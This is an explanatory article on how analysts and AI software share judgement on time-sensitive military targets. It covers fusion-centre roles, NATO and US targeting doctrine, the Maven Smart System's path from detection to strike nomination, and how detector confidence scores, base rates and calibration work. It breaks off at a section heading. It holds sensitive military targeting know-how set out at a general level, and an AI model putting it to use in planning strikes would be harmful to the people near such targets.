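# How analysts and AI systems share judgement on time-sensitive targets in intelligence fusion centres

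## What is an intelligence fusion centre, and what is a time-sensitive target?

An intelligence fusion centre is an office where analysts combine reports from many kinds of source into one assessment. Military fusion centres work day and night, and part of their work concerns targets, which are objects, places or people that a commander might decide to attack. Software now does some of the searching by scanning images, video and other data, and it raises an alert when it detects an object, person or pattern of interest. An analyst then judges whether the alert should go further. Analysts have the least time to decide when the alert concerns a time-sensitive target, one that military forces must strike quickly because it is dangerous or will soon move or vanish.

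Much of what outsiders know about the formal process comes from doctrine, the official guidance that armed forces write for their own staffs. The main public texts are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting by more than one armed service, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). Both describe how staffs should work, so they are not evidence of how any particular shift did work. ALSSA, a doctrine office that the US services share, has a more detailed manual, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted.

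### Sources and staff

NATO's Intelligence Fusion Centre opened in October 2006 at RAF Molesworth, an air base in Cambridgeshire, England. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 17 member countries would share intelligence there, and quoted the alliance's top commander, General James Jones: "The purpose of this center is to share, not to protect". Best (2014), in *SACEUR dedicates new NIFC building*, reported that 26 NATO nations and one non-member took part. The base also houses NATO's Centralised Targeting Capacity, which uses all kinds of intelligence to build target folders. Cochran (2024), in *Construction underway at Molesworth to advance European security initiatives*, reported that construction had begun there on a new intelligence complex for about 1,700 people. Other fusion cells are far smaller and work inside a single headquarters.

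A fusion centre receives still images from satellites and aircraft, and video from drones, which sometimes watch one spot for hours. It also receives intercepted radio, telephone and radar signals, and reports from human sources on what they have seen or heard. Analysts also search open sources such as news, social media and commercial maps. Each source has gaps. An image can show a long vehicle under a net but not who drives it. An intercept can reveal that a missile unit is transmitting but place it only somewhere in a valley. A human report may be accurate but six hours old. Fusion means checking these pieces against each other until they support one account or rule it out.

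Job titles differ between countries and headquarters, but the main roles are these:

- The imagery analyst studies pictures and video. A vacancy notice on the job board Jobijoba, apparently copied from NATO, lists the duties as identifying potential targets, highlighting existing ones and finding "collateral concerns", meaning people and buildings nearby that a strike might harm.
- The all-source analyst sets the imagery beside intercepts, human reports and open sources, and writes the assessment.
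- The targeting officer, or "targeteer" in US usage, turns the assessment into a target file that records what the thing is, where it is and what it does for the enemy.
- The watch chief runs the shift. This person decides which alerts get an analyst's time and a sensor's attention, and what leaves the centre.
- The legal adviser reviews proposed targets against the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire. NATO expects its legal advisers to ask for specific intelligence when they need it.
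- The commander decides, or delegates the decision to a named officer. NATO's term for this power is target engagement authority.

The commander and the legal adviser often sit outside the fusion centre, in or near an operations centre. Intelligence staff describe the target and operations staff organise the strike, so the fusion centre has to pass its assessment to another organisation. According to a NATO vacancy notice for an analyst with two years' experience in a fusion centre or similar setting, 12-hour shifts, including at weekends, are likely during a crisis or major exercise.

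In the United States, "fusion center" also refers to centers run by states and large cities, most of which were set up in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These centers share information about crime, terrorism and other threats among local police, state agencies and the federal Department of Homeland Security, but they do not nominate targets for military attack.

### What makes a target time-sensitive

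The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a "target" as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy and that a force is considering for some action. The word implies less in doctrine than in ordinary speech, since the force may not have decided to act. NATO warns its staffs that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

A time-sensitive target, in the US definition, is one that the joint force commander (the officer in charge of all services in an operation) has validated as requiring an immediate response. It must either endanger friendly forces, now or soon, or be a "highly lucrative, fleeting target of opportunity", where "lucrative" means militarily valuable. NATO's definition is nearly the same and adds that there is no time to follow the standard targeting timeline. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe such targets as normally "known but not located". Their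 example is mobile ballistic missiles, which planners know the enemy has but cannot currently locate. They also mention a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, and a wanted enemy leader whose location has just been discovered.

Under US doctrine, an urgent target counts as time-sensitive only if the joint force commander designates it as such, after weighing and accepting the higher risk of acting fast. Commanders one level down, who lead the air, land or sea component, may consider other targets just as urgent. If the joint force commander declines to list these, they become "component-critical targets" and may still be handled quickly. In NATO, the alliance's governing council must also approve the sets of targets from which time-sensitive ones come. NATO tells commanders to limit the number of categories, "or else these priorities may become meaningless".

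Military doctrine also distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about and schedule in advance. Dynamic targeting covers those that staff identify too late, or do not select in time, to include in the plan. The two differ in timing, not in the type of target, and dynamic targeting usually takes place within the current 24-hour period. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* introduced both terms to replace "planned" and "immediate". Each category has two parts.

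| Kind of target | Category | What staff know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Deliberate | The target, and the time of the strike |
| On-call | Deliberate in planning, usually dynamic in execution | The target and a ready plan, but no time; forces act when they locate it |
| Unscheduled | Dynamic | The target exists, but it is not on the current strike list |
| Unanticipated | Dynamic | Nothing; nobody expected it to be there |

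Time-sensitive targets can fall in any row. A mobile launcher is often an on-call target. Staff agree months ahead what they will do about one, then wait for someone to find it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before a strike. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, and how much is enough is a matter of judgement.

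### Nomination and the checks on it

A nomination is a proposal, backed by intelligence, that commanders consider a target for attack. Unlike an alert, which a machine generates, a nomination comes from a person or a staff. Official usage is looser. In US doctrine, an entity can enter the files as a "target development nomination" long before anyone proposes to attack it, and components later nominate finished targets for the strike list.

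A decision-support system is software that provides information or recommendations to a person, who formally makes the decision. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for AI-assisted intelligence and targeting.

Vetting is a check on whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. US doctrine, set by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes it optional. The commander requests it from the intelligence agencies for targets that have a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have civilian as well as military uses. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take resources from the risky cases. An unfavourable result is meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and does not bind the commander. NATO dropped the term from the 2021 edition of its doctrine because it considers vetting a national responsibility.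 It replaced vetting with "quality control", in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the material and inform whoever validates the target.

Validation is the check on whether striking the target would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. Operations staff lead it. A board usually validates planned targets, while in a dynamic case validation happens during the hunt. NATO includes the accuracy and credibility of the sources in validation, so it separates the two checks less clearly than the American text does.

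Positive identification is the required degree of certainty that the thing a force is about to strike is a lawful target. The American definition lists visual recognition, electronic sensors and systems that tell friend from foe as methods. NATO's definition also sets a standard, "reasonable certainty" that the entity is a valid military objective, and treats its function and location separately. An analyst can locate a building to the metre and still be wrong about what goes on inside. Neither definition expresses the required certainty as a percentage. The NATO commander sets minimum requirements for each operation, which may include data from more than one sensor.

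### Six steps, with an invented missile launcher

US forces divide dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The following example is invented but uses this official sequence. A commander has listed loaded ballistic missile launchers as time-sensitive targets. Intelligence staff have studied the enemy's habits and marked the valleys where launchers probably hide.

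At 02:10, software scanning drone images flags a long vehicle beside a tree line in one of those valleys, which begins the find step. The vehicle is so far only an "emerging target", a detection that merits evaluation. It could be a launcher, a timber lorry, a fuel tanker or a decoy. The analyst can keep looking, discard it, enter it on the no-strike list of protected objects, pass it to the deliberate planners or treat it as a potential target that needs dynamic targeting. In this case, the analyst sees a cab and wheel spacing that fit a launcher and nominates the vehicle for further work.

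To fix the target, the watch chief moves a second drone and asks for recent intercepts. The new video shows what looks like a missile on the vehicle's back, and an intercept places a missile unit's radio in the same valley. This step should yield positive identification, a location precise enough to aim a weapon, and an estimate of the time left. Past launchers have stayed in one place for about 40 minutes, so the staff assume this one will leave by 02:50. Certified specialists measure the coordinates. NATO cannot do this itself and relies on member states.

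During the track step, a sensor must keep the vehicle in view. At 02:24 cloud blocks the video for six minutes, and when it clears, two long vehicles are on the road. The staff have lost continuity, and under US doctrine they probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. They match one vehicle to the earlier pictures and resume tracking. NATO also uses this step to watch the daily movements of civilians nearby.

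The fourth step, confusingly named "target", contains the decision. It begins with validation, after which staff check restrictions, estimate harm to civilians, choose a weapon and clear the airspace. The officer with engagement authority then approves or refuses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff admit that all this can take a long time, and they allow staff to begin parts of it during the earlier steps. Decisions made in advance save more time. A sample table in NATO's doctrine has a row for a loaded Scud launcher. It reserves the decision to the joint commander, requires both intelligence and operations staff to contribute to the identification, and sets the acceptable risk to friendly forces at "high". If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, any available asset should engage it immediately. With these decisions already made, the main question left on the night is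 whether the vehicle is a loaded launcher.

At 02:41 the commander approves and the engage step begins. The order must reach an aircraft's crew and be understood. Identification continues until the weapon lands, because a bus may pull up beside the launcher. In the assess step, staff look for damage and may recommend a second strike if the first clearly missed. NATO adds a seventh step, "exploit", before assessment, to use any opportunity the strike creates.

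The steps can overlap, and an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out all six alone. Find, fix, track and assess are mostly intelligence work. The fourth step starts from a target that analysts have already identified and located, so the lawyer and the operations officer largely work from the analyst's description. If that description is wrong, they may apply every rule correctly to the wrong object.

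### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" recur in public debate about such systems. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve before it goes on, while a system with a human on the loop goes on unless the person supervising it steps in. An analyst who must confirm the 02:10 alert before anyone else receives it is in the loop. If the software instead sent every alert to the operations centre unless the analyst withdrew it within a minute, the analyst would be on the loop.

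"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe what happens when the person does nothing. They don't specify how much time the person has, what evidence is on the screen, or whether the person can realistically refuse at that hour with a commander waiting. An analyst who spends ten minutes comparing the video with last month's pictures and concludes that the vehicle is a timber lorry is in the loop. So is an analyst with forty alerts in the queue who sees a box around a truck and presses "approve" after nine seconds. An attentive supervisor on the loop could well catch more mistakes than the second analyst.

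The phrases also don't specify which loop is meant. A commander who approves each strike is in the loop for the engagement, even if software chose which vehicles the analysts looked at. If the software misses a launcher, the commander won't learn of it unless an analyst finds it by other means.

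## How does a machine alert become a target nomination?

In the Maven Smart System, an alert becomes a nomination when a person confirms something the software has marked on an image and proposes it as a possible target. Outsiders know only the outline of this process. The fullest account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on public demonstrations, press reports, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that builds the platform. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is based on interviews with soldiers and contractors who developed the system and observation of their work, but it omits operational details because the military was still using the system.

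The name "Maven" can be confusing because it refers to both a programme and a platform. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that develops computer-vision models (programs that recognise objects in images), among other things. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people use the results. When an analyst says "Maven" missed a launcher, the model may have failed to recognise it, or the platform may never have received the image.

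### Origins in the Scarlet Dragon exercises

The workflow took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Before then, according to Probasco, the Army staffs who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite images and passed requests and permissions by hand. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer, took up the idea in the corps.

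Soldiers in the exercises practised the whole sequence, from finding possible targets, through assigning the lawful ones to firing units, to shooting at them. They started with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in the development, which ran in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises.

General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting was rather than by software milestones. According to Probasco, this gave the developers room to change direction. It also led them to shape the platform around getting through the sequence quickly. They did this on ranges that presumably held few of the buses and timber lorries that make identification hard in a war.

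### From a sensor to the target list

Suppose the invented 02:10 alert, about a long vehicle beside a tree line, arrives through Maven. The drone that filmed the vehicle is one of many feeds. Manson reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The feeds include drone video, radar and intercepted signals. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) also lists troop records and supply data. Someone has to connect each feed beforehand, and users can then switch types of data on and off. Cukor has said that staff once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data, though that figure sounds like an impression rather than a measurement.

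A computer-vision model scans the video automatically. When it detects something that resembles an object it was trained to recognise, a yellow box with a label appears on the analyst's screen. How far to trust the label depends on the object and the conditions. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had got worse as the weather changed, and that they had worked with its developers to improve it. Analysts therefore have some influence over the model, but during an operation they can only choose a different algorithm or ignore the label.

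The platform also puts targets on a shared map. A screenshot in heise online's *Palantir*, a news report on the platform, shows a satellite image of Woody Island, a Chinese base in the South China Sea, overlaid with range rings, unit symbols, targets and the outlines of airfield and port facilities. Probasco notes that what users see depends on their role and security clearance. An allied officer and an American analyst may therefore see different evidence about the same area.

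The analyst now confirms or rejects the label, checking only whether it fits the object in the box. CSIS calls this step "validation", a term military doctrine uses for testing whether a strike would be lawful and useful. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrating the platform to the public in March 2026: "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection." The detection then moves into a workflow. CSIS considers the review quick and straightforward, and asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it cites no error count to support this.

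A confirmed label is still a weak basis for a nomination. In the example, the analyst also wants the intercept that places a missile unit in the valley, and earlier pictures of the same tree line. Before Maven, finding these could mean consulting several disconnected systems or collecting printouts from terminals in different places. Now the analyst can move between types of sensor on one map. After checking the evidence, the analyst may keep the label, change it to "fuel tanker", or drop the vehicle. In DefenseScoop's account, Stanley's demonstration went straight from the detection to the workflow. It did not show how much corroboration, if any, the software requires before a detection can enter the workflow.

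The alert becomes a nomination when the analyst puts the vehicle forward. Palantir's documents list "target management" as one of the platform's six basic functions. The nomination joins other possible targets, and staff can still rank it low or remove it. Probasco reports that Army leaders count both choosing and dismissing a target as decisions.

### Weapons, approval and the aftermath

An algorithm then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike the vehicle and ranks them. In the demonstrations CSIS describes, the user compares the options by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and selects one. The user does not have to choose the top-ranked option. CSIS says Maven includes information about nearby civilians in the same interface, but does not list likely harm to them among its examples of what the user compares.

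The request next goes up the chain of command. Probasco describes software that carries it along the Army's accepted decision process, so the officer with engagement authority approves or refuses it much as before. CSIS writes more loosely that once a user has selected a weapon, that user "can order the strike". The difference matters because software that only relays requests leaves the decision with the officer, while the CSIS wording implies that the user can make it. Doctrine supports Probasco's reading, since it reserves the decision to the commander or a named delegate. Neither description specifies whether the officer sees the original video with the analyst's doubts attached, or only a symbol, a label and a recommended weapon.

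After the strike, staff watch the site through the same feeds, and analysts examine the damage and store their assessments in the platform. They may find that the vehicle was never a launcher. That would be useful to the people who train the model, but CSIS does not say whether such findings reach them.

### What language models have added

The yellow boxes come from computer vision. Palantir later added language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, through software called its Artificial Intelligence Platform. They work mostly with text and the output of other models. The evidence for what they do in Maven varies a good deal by function. CSIS has seen Palantir's documentation for some functions. Palantir or Pentagon officials have demonstrated others in public, sometimes with made-up scenarios. The rest are known only from interviews and leaks. For example, Capital Brief relays a Washington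 Post story in which unnamed sources said Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, was used for real-time targeting and for prioritising targets in the 2026 war with Iran.

| Function | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing documents that a user uploads, which would include summarising them | Documented | Palantir papers on a tool called Maven Threads |
| Building assistants and small automated functions without writing code | Documented | Palantir papers on Maven Agent Studio and Maven Logic |
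| Searching the rules on what intelligence allies may receive | Documented | Palantir papers on "machine-assisted disclosure" |
| Answering plain-language questions about detections | Demonstrated | A Palantir blog post of March 2026 |
| Proposing courses of action | Demonstrated | A Palantir video of 2023 with a notional scenario; Stanley's presentation also showed proposals, without a clear statement of which software made them |
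| Finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | Reported | Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, in Manson's book |
| Helping to set priorities among targets in Iran | Reported | Unnamed sources in the Washington Post |

Most of the documented functions are clerical, and the functions closest to choosing a target have the least evidence. This may reflect secrecy more than how the system is used in practice. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's presentation was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the platform does. The official also said viewers had wrongly concluded from it that AI was running the war.

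An analyst can check a single yellow box against the picture and disagree with it, but a pattern reported by a language model is harder to check because it may rest on many detections. For example, a model might report that fuel lorries have gathered at three sites over four nights, which suggests that a missile unit is preparing to move. If that report rests on 60 detections, it summarises human judgements only if analysts confirmed them. If nobody looked at them, the report is one model's interpretation of another's unchecked detections, and it will probably sound just as fluent. In one example from Palantir's blog post, an outside AI system generates the detections and the platform makes them available to a language-model assistant. CSIS's description of that example mentions no human confirmation between the two steps.

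The weapon rankings may not involve a language model. CSIS attributes them to a "recommendation algorithm", and calculating distance, fuel and flying time does not require a language model.

### The platform in late 2026

Maven is now in routine use across the US military. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport, already used it. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands concerned. According to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, the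 Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of September. The Pentagon uses this term for an approved programme with its own place in the budget. In his memo, Feinberg promised stable funding, rigorous testing and clear accountability. He also moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had produced the computer-vision models, to Stanley's office. The budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

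It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Harper, writing eight days before it, mentioned the order but not its completion, and Vincent's October article on the Marine Corps does not mention completion either. DefenseScoop (2026) also quotes a 2024 Palantir press release in which the company said Maven had already become a program of record in 2023. That release seems to refer to the wider project under the geospatial agency, while Feinberg's order concerns the platform.

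Maven's language models came from Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, until 2026. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

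Michael named two replacements on Maven, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Google also has an agreement to supply classified networks, but Michael did not list its Gemini model among those Maven's users had tried. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Michael said users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Anthropic's and found Grok much faster than both. An analyst cannot learn from these remarks whether the new models make fewer mistakes, or different ones, when summarising a night's detections.

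### Wiesbaden and Delta

In 2022 the United States and Ukraine set up a fusion centre in Wiesbaden, Germany, that divided the same work between the two countries. *The Partnership*, Adam Entous's New York Times investigation of March 2025, describes the centre and is based on more than 300 interviews. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, Kurilla's successor at the 18th Airborne Corps, led the American side, so the unit that ran the Scarlet Dragon exercises was soon passing targets in a real war. Lieutenant General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi led the Ukrainian side.

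Entous reported that American and Ukrainian officers met each morning and chose the Russian weapons and units most worth striking. They gave the list to the fusion centre, where analysts worked out the locations. The Americans called these locations "points of interest", so that an official could truthfully deny having passed a "target" to Ukraine. Ukrainian forces carried out the strikes. The United States at first excluded anything on Russian soil, and it placed tighter controls on HIMARS, the rocket launchers it had supplied. Ukrainian crews were supposed to fire these only at coordinates from the Americans, who could deactivate the electronic card that each launcher needed.

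This reverses the order of the Maven example, in which a model flags a vehicle and people then decide whether it matters. In Wiesbaden, analysts looked for targets that people had already decided were important, so a stray detection was less likely to determine what they pursued. The weakness was that American officers did not reveal how they had found a target, so the Ukrainians received a location without the evidence behind it. They could refuse to shoot, but they could hardly re-examine the identification, and they had to judge the intelligence largely by whether the strikes hit.

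Ukraine's platform, Delta, is closer to Maven in purpose. In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, the military analyst Peter Layton describes Delta as a decision-support system that combines information from many sources. Its use spread widely through the Ukrainian forces in 2023. Layton argues that software of this kind favours things that can be counted, such as destroyed equipment, over an enemy commander's state of mind. He calls a link between Delta and the static fighting of 2023 "conceivable, but unprovable". It is easier to accept that a target list that begins with detections will fill up with whatever the models detect well.

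NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its missions. Some member states already knew the system from a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. NATO has published less about the workflow than the United States has, so it is hard to tell who in the alliance confirms a detection and who only receives it.

### Shifts, queues and handovers

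Stanley traced Project Maven's original purpose to the limits of human attention. People who watch video for 16 hours a day "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". According to CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan in some cases filmed around the clock without anyone ever reviewing the footage. Software can scan all the footage, but people must then clear the alerts it produces, which keep arriving through the night.

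In a hypothetical fusion centre, software raises 40 alerts an hour and two analysts each take two minutes to review one. Together they can review 60 an hour, so they keep up. At 03:00, a batch of satellite images adds 200 alerts at once. If the analysts work in order of arrival, an alert that comes in at 03:01 waits about three hours and 20 minutes. A launcher that moves after 40 minutes will have left before anyone reviews the alert. Because new alerts keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes ten hours to clear.

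The watch chief can call in more people or have the analysts take the most urgent alerts first. CSIS does not explain how Maven orders alerts that are waiting for review. Sorting by urgency has to use the information the software already has, mainly the label, the location and the model's score, so a launcher that the model has labelled as a lorry goes to the back of the queue.

In a centre with 12-hour shifts, the backlog in this example would outlast the night shift. At the handover, a shared screen lets the incoming analysts see which vehicles are under review, nominated or awaiting approval. They also need to know what the night shift rejected, and why. For example, an analyst might dismiss a vehicle at 05:50 because its wheel spacing is wrong for a launcher, then go home without recording that. If the software flags the same vehicle again at 06:20, the day analyst has to repeat the assessment,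 or misses the wheel spacing and nominates the vehicle.

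## What does a machine's confidence score tell an analyst?

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a model attaches to its own output. In the invented launcher example, the box around the vehicle might carry the label "launcher" and the score 0.87. An analyst can safely read this as an 87 percent chance that the vehicle is a missile launcher only if someone has compared the model's scores with known outcomes, in similar conditions, and found that they match.

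### How a detector produces a score

A detector is a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. It searches an image for regions that resemble the objects in its training data and draws a box around each. For every box, it calculates a raw number for each class of object it was trained to detect, and a higher number means a closer resemblance. Many detectors then use a function called softmax to turn the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1.

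Suppose the raw numbers for the 02:10 vehicle are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 0 for "background". Softmax raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each number, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum. "Launcher" gets about 0.87, "lorry" 0.12 and "background" 0.02, so the screen shows "launcher, 0.87".

This calculation does not account for how many launchers are in the area or how often earlier boxes with the same score proved right. It also divides the total only among the classes on the list. If fuel tankers are not listed, the system must still label a tanker as a launcher, a lorry or background, and it may give that label a high score because it is the nearest match.

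Each confidence score applies to one box in the image and one label. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) points out that a single image can contain hundreds of boxes. A high score for "truck" does not establish that the truck belongs to the enemy. Defense One (2025) quoted Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), as saying that "you need to have layers", meaning several kinds of data, to tell combatants from others.

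Some systems also score the wider judgement of whether something is a threat. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches an interface for an officer guarding a military camp. The screen shows the system's confidence in its threat analysis and the features that contributed most, such as a vehicle's speed and direction. In the same scenario, people moving near the camp turn out to be children playing. A detector could have scored them correctly as "person" without telling the officer whether they were a threat.

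### Thresholds and base rates

Software usually raises an alert only if a box's score is above a threshold that a developer or user sets. With a lower threshold, the software finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for them, and raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), which reports an experiment in which people searched images for armed individuals, has useful terms for these errors. The hit rate is the share of targets the searcher finds, and the miss rate is the share the searcher doesn't find. A false alarm is an unarmed person whom the searcher marks as a target. The paper also separates targets that people never looked at directly from those they looked at but failed to recognise. A detector's misses divide in a similar way, since lowering the threshold can recover a launcher that got a low score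 but not one the detector never drew a box around.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of examined objects that are real targets. Suppose the software examines 20,000 objects in one night, of which 20 are launchers. If it flags 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else, it produces 18 correct alerts and about 400 false ones. About 4 percent of the alerts are then correct.

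Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the probability of a correct alert by the probability of any alert:

P(launcher, given an alert) = (0.90 × 0.001) ÷ (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

The base rate here is 0.001, or 20 in 20,000. An alert is 45 times as likely for a launcher as for another object (0.90 / 0.02), which is strong evidence. But the odds that an object is a launcher start at 1 to 999, so an alert raises them to only 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22.

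For the analyst, the share of this detector's alerts that are correct and the number of launchers it misses are more useful than its overall accuracy. The detector is right about 98 percent of all objects, but a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

The next table shows how both might change with the threshold. The row for 0.50 repeats the example, and the other figures are invented.

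| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 19 | 1 | 1,598 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 18 | 2 | 400 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 14 | 6 | 60 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 67% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many people are on shift. If a missed launcher could fire on a city, a commander may prefer 400 false alerts to four more missed launchers. But at two minutes each, 418 alerts take one analyst about 14 hours to review, and some of the 18 launchers will have left by then. CSIS's account of Maven doesn't cover thresholds, so it is unclear whether a watch chief can change one during the night.

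The base rate can change the share of alerts that are right more than the threshold does. If the same detector, at the same 0.50 threshold, scans a missile depot where 50 of the 200 vehicles are launchers, it flags 45 launchers and three other vehicles, so 94 percent of its alerts are right.

A similar argument appears in Bateman and Manson's interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026). Manson said US planners expect to accept more risk of error in a Pacific sea war than on land. She was told that commercial ships would have had time to leave, so everything remaining in a given stretch of sea could count as hostile. This assumes a very high base rate of hostile ships. If fishing boats stay behind, the assumption is wrong, and the detector's scores won't show this.

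### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar conditions, gives the usual test. If a detector is calibrated, about 80 percent of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct.

The commonest summary measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, Guo and colleagues introduced the modern way of estimating it and concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. The tester sorts predictions into groups, or "bins", with similar scores. In each bin the tester finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct predictions, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

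ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the bins". For bin m, nₘ is the number of predictions, aₘ the share that were correct and cₘ the average score. N is the total number of predictions. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction.

Here is an invented test of 1,000 boxes.

| Boxes in bin | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
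|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.13, which means scores and results differ by 13 percentage points on average. The gap is 25 points in the top bin, which holds the boxes an analyst is most likely to act on, but that bin adds least to the average because it is small. A centre that buys software because of its low ECE should also ask for the figures for each bin.

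ECE must be adapted for detectors, because an image can have many boxes and a box can have the right label but be slightly out of place. The microscopy study bins individual detections instead of whole images. It also describes earlier work that grouped detections by box position and size, which would show whether scores were less reliable for, say, small objects near the edge of the frame.

A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. If a program gave each of the 20,000 objects a score of 0.001 for "launcher", it would be perfectly calibrated, since one object in a thousand is a launcher, but it would not help anyone find one. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call this the weakest form of calibration. They divide all cases into groups and count a model as calibrated for that division if its confidence in a label equals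 the label's average probability within each group. The test is easy to pass when all cases are in one group. It gets harder as the groups get smaller, until the model must give the true probability for every individual case.

The choice of groups matters to an analyst because tonight's vehicle belongs to many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 boxes have a score of 0.9 and 900 are correct, so the scores look sound. If 100 of those boxes came from snow-covered ground and only 40 of these were correct, then 860 of the other 900 were correct, or about 96 percent. An analyst looking at a snowy valley should use the 40 percent figure, but can't know that if the test report gives only the overall figure.

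Developers can correct scores after training. A simple method, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant before softmax converts them to scores. The developer picks the constant that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled examples. With a constant of 2, the vehicle's raw numbers fall from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0, and its "launcher" score drops from 0.87 to 0.67, but the label stays the same. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* cites a systematic study by Kuzucu and colleagues, who found that well-designed corrections made after training can outperform methods built into training.

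None of these corrections covers vehicles the detector never marked. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so there is none to correct. Its experiments instead derived this probability from the detectors' scores. For test areas of one fixed size, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. When the same correction was applied to areas of other sizes, the error returned to roughly its original level. An analyst who sees no boxes along a tree line therefore can't cite the software to report it as "clear, 95 percent".

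### When conditions differ from the training data

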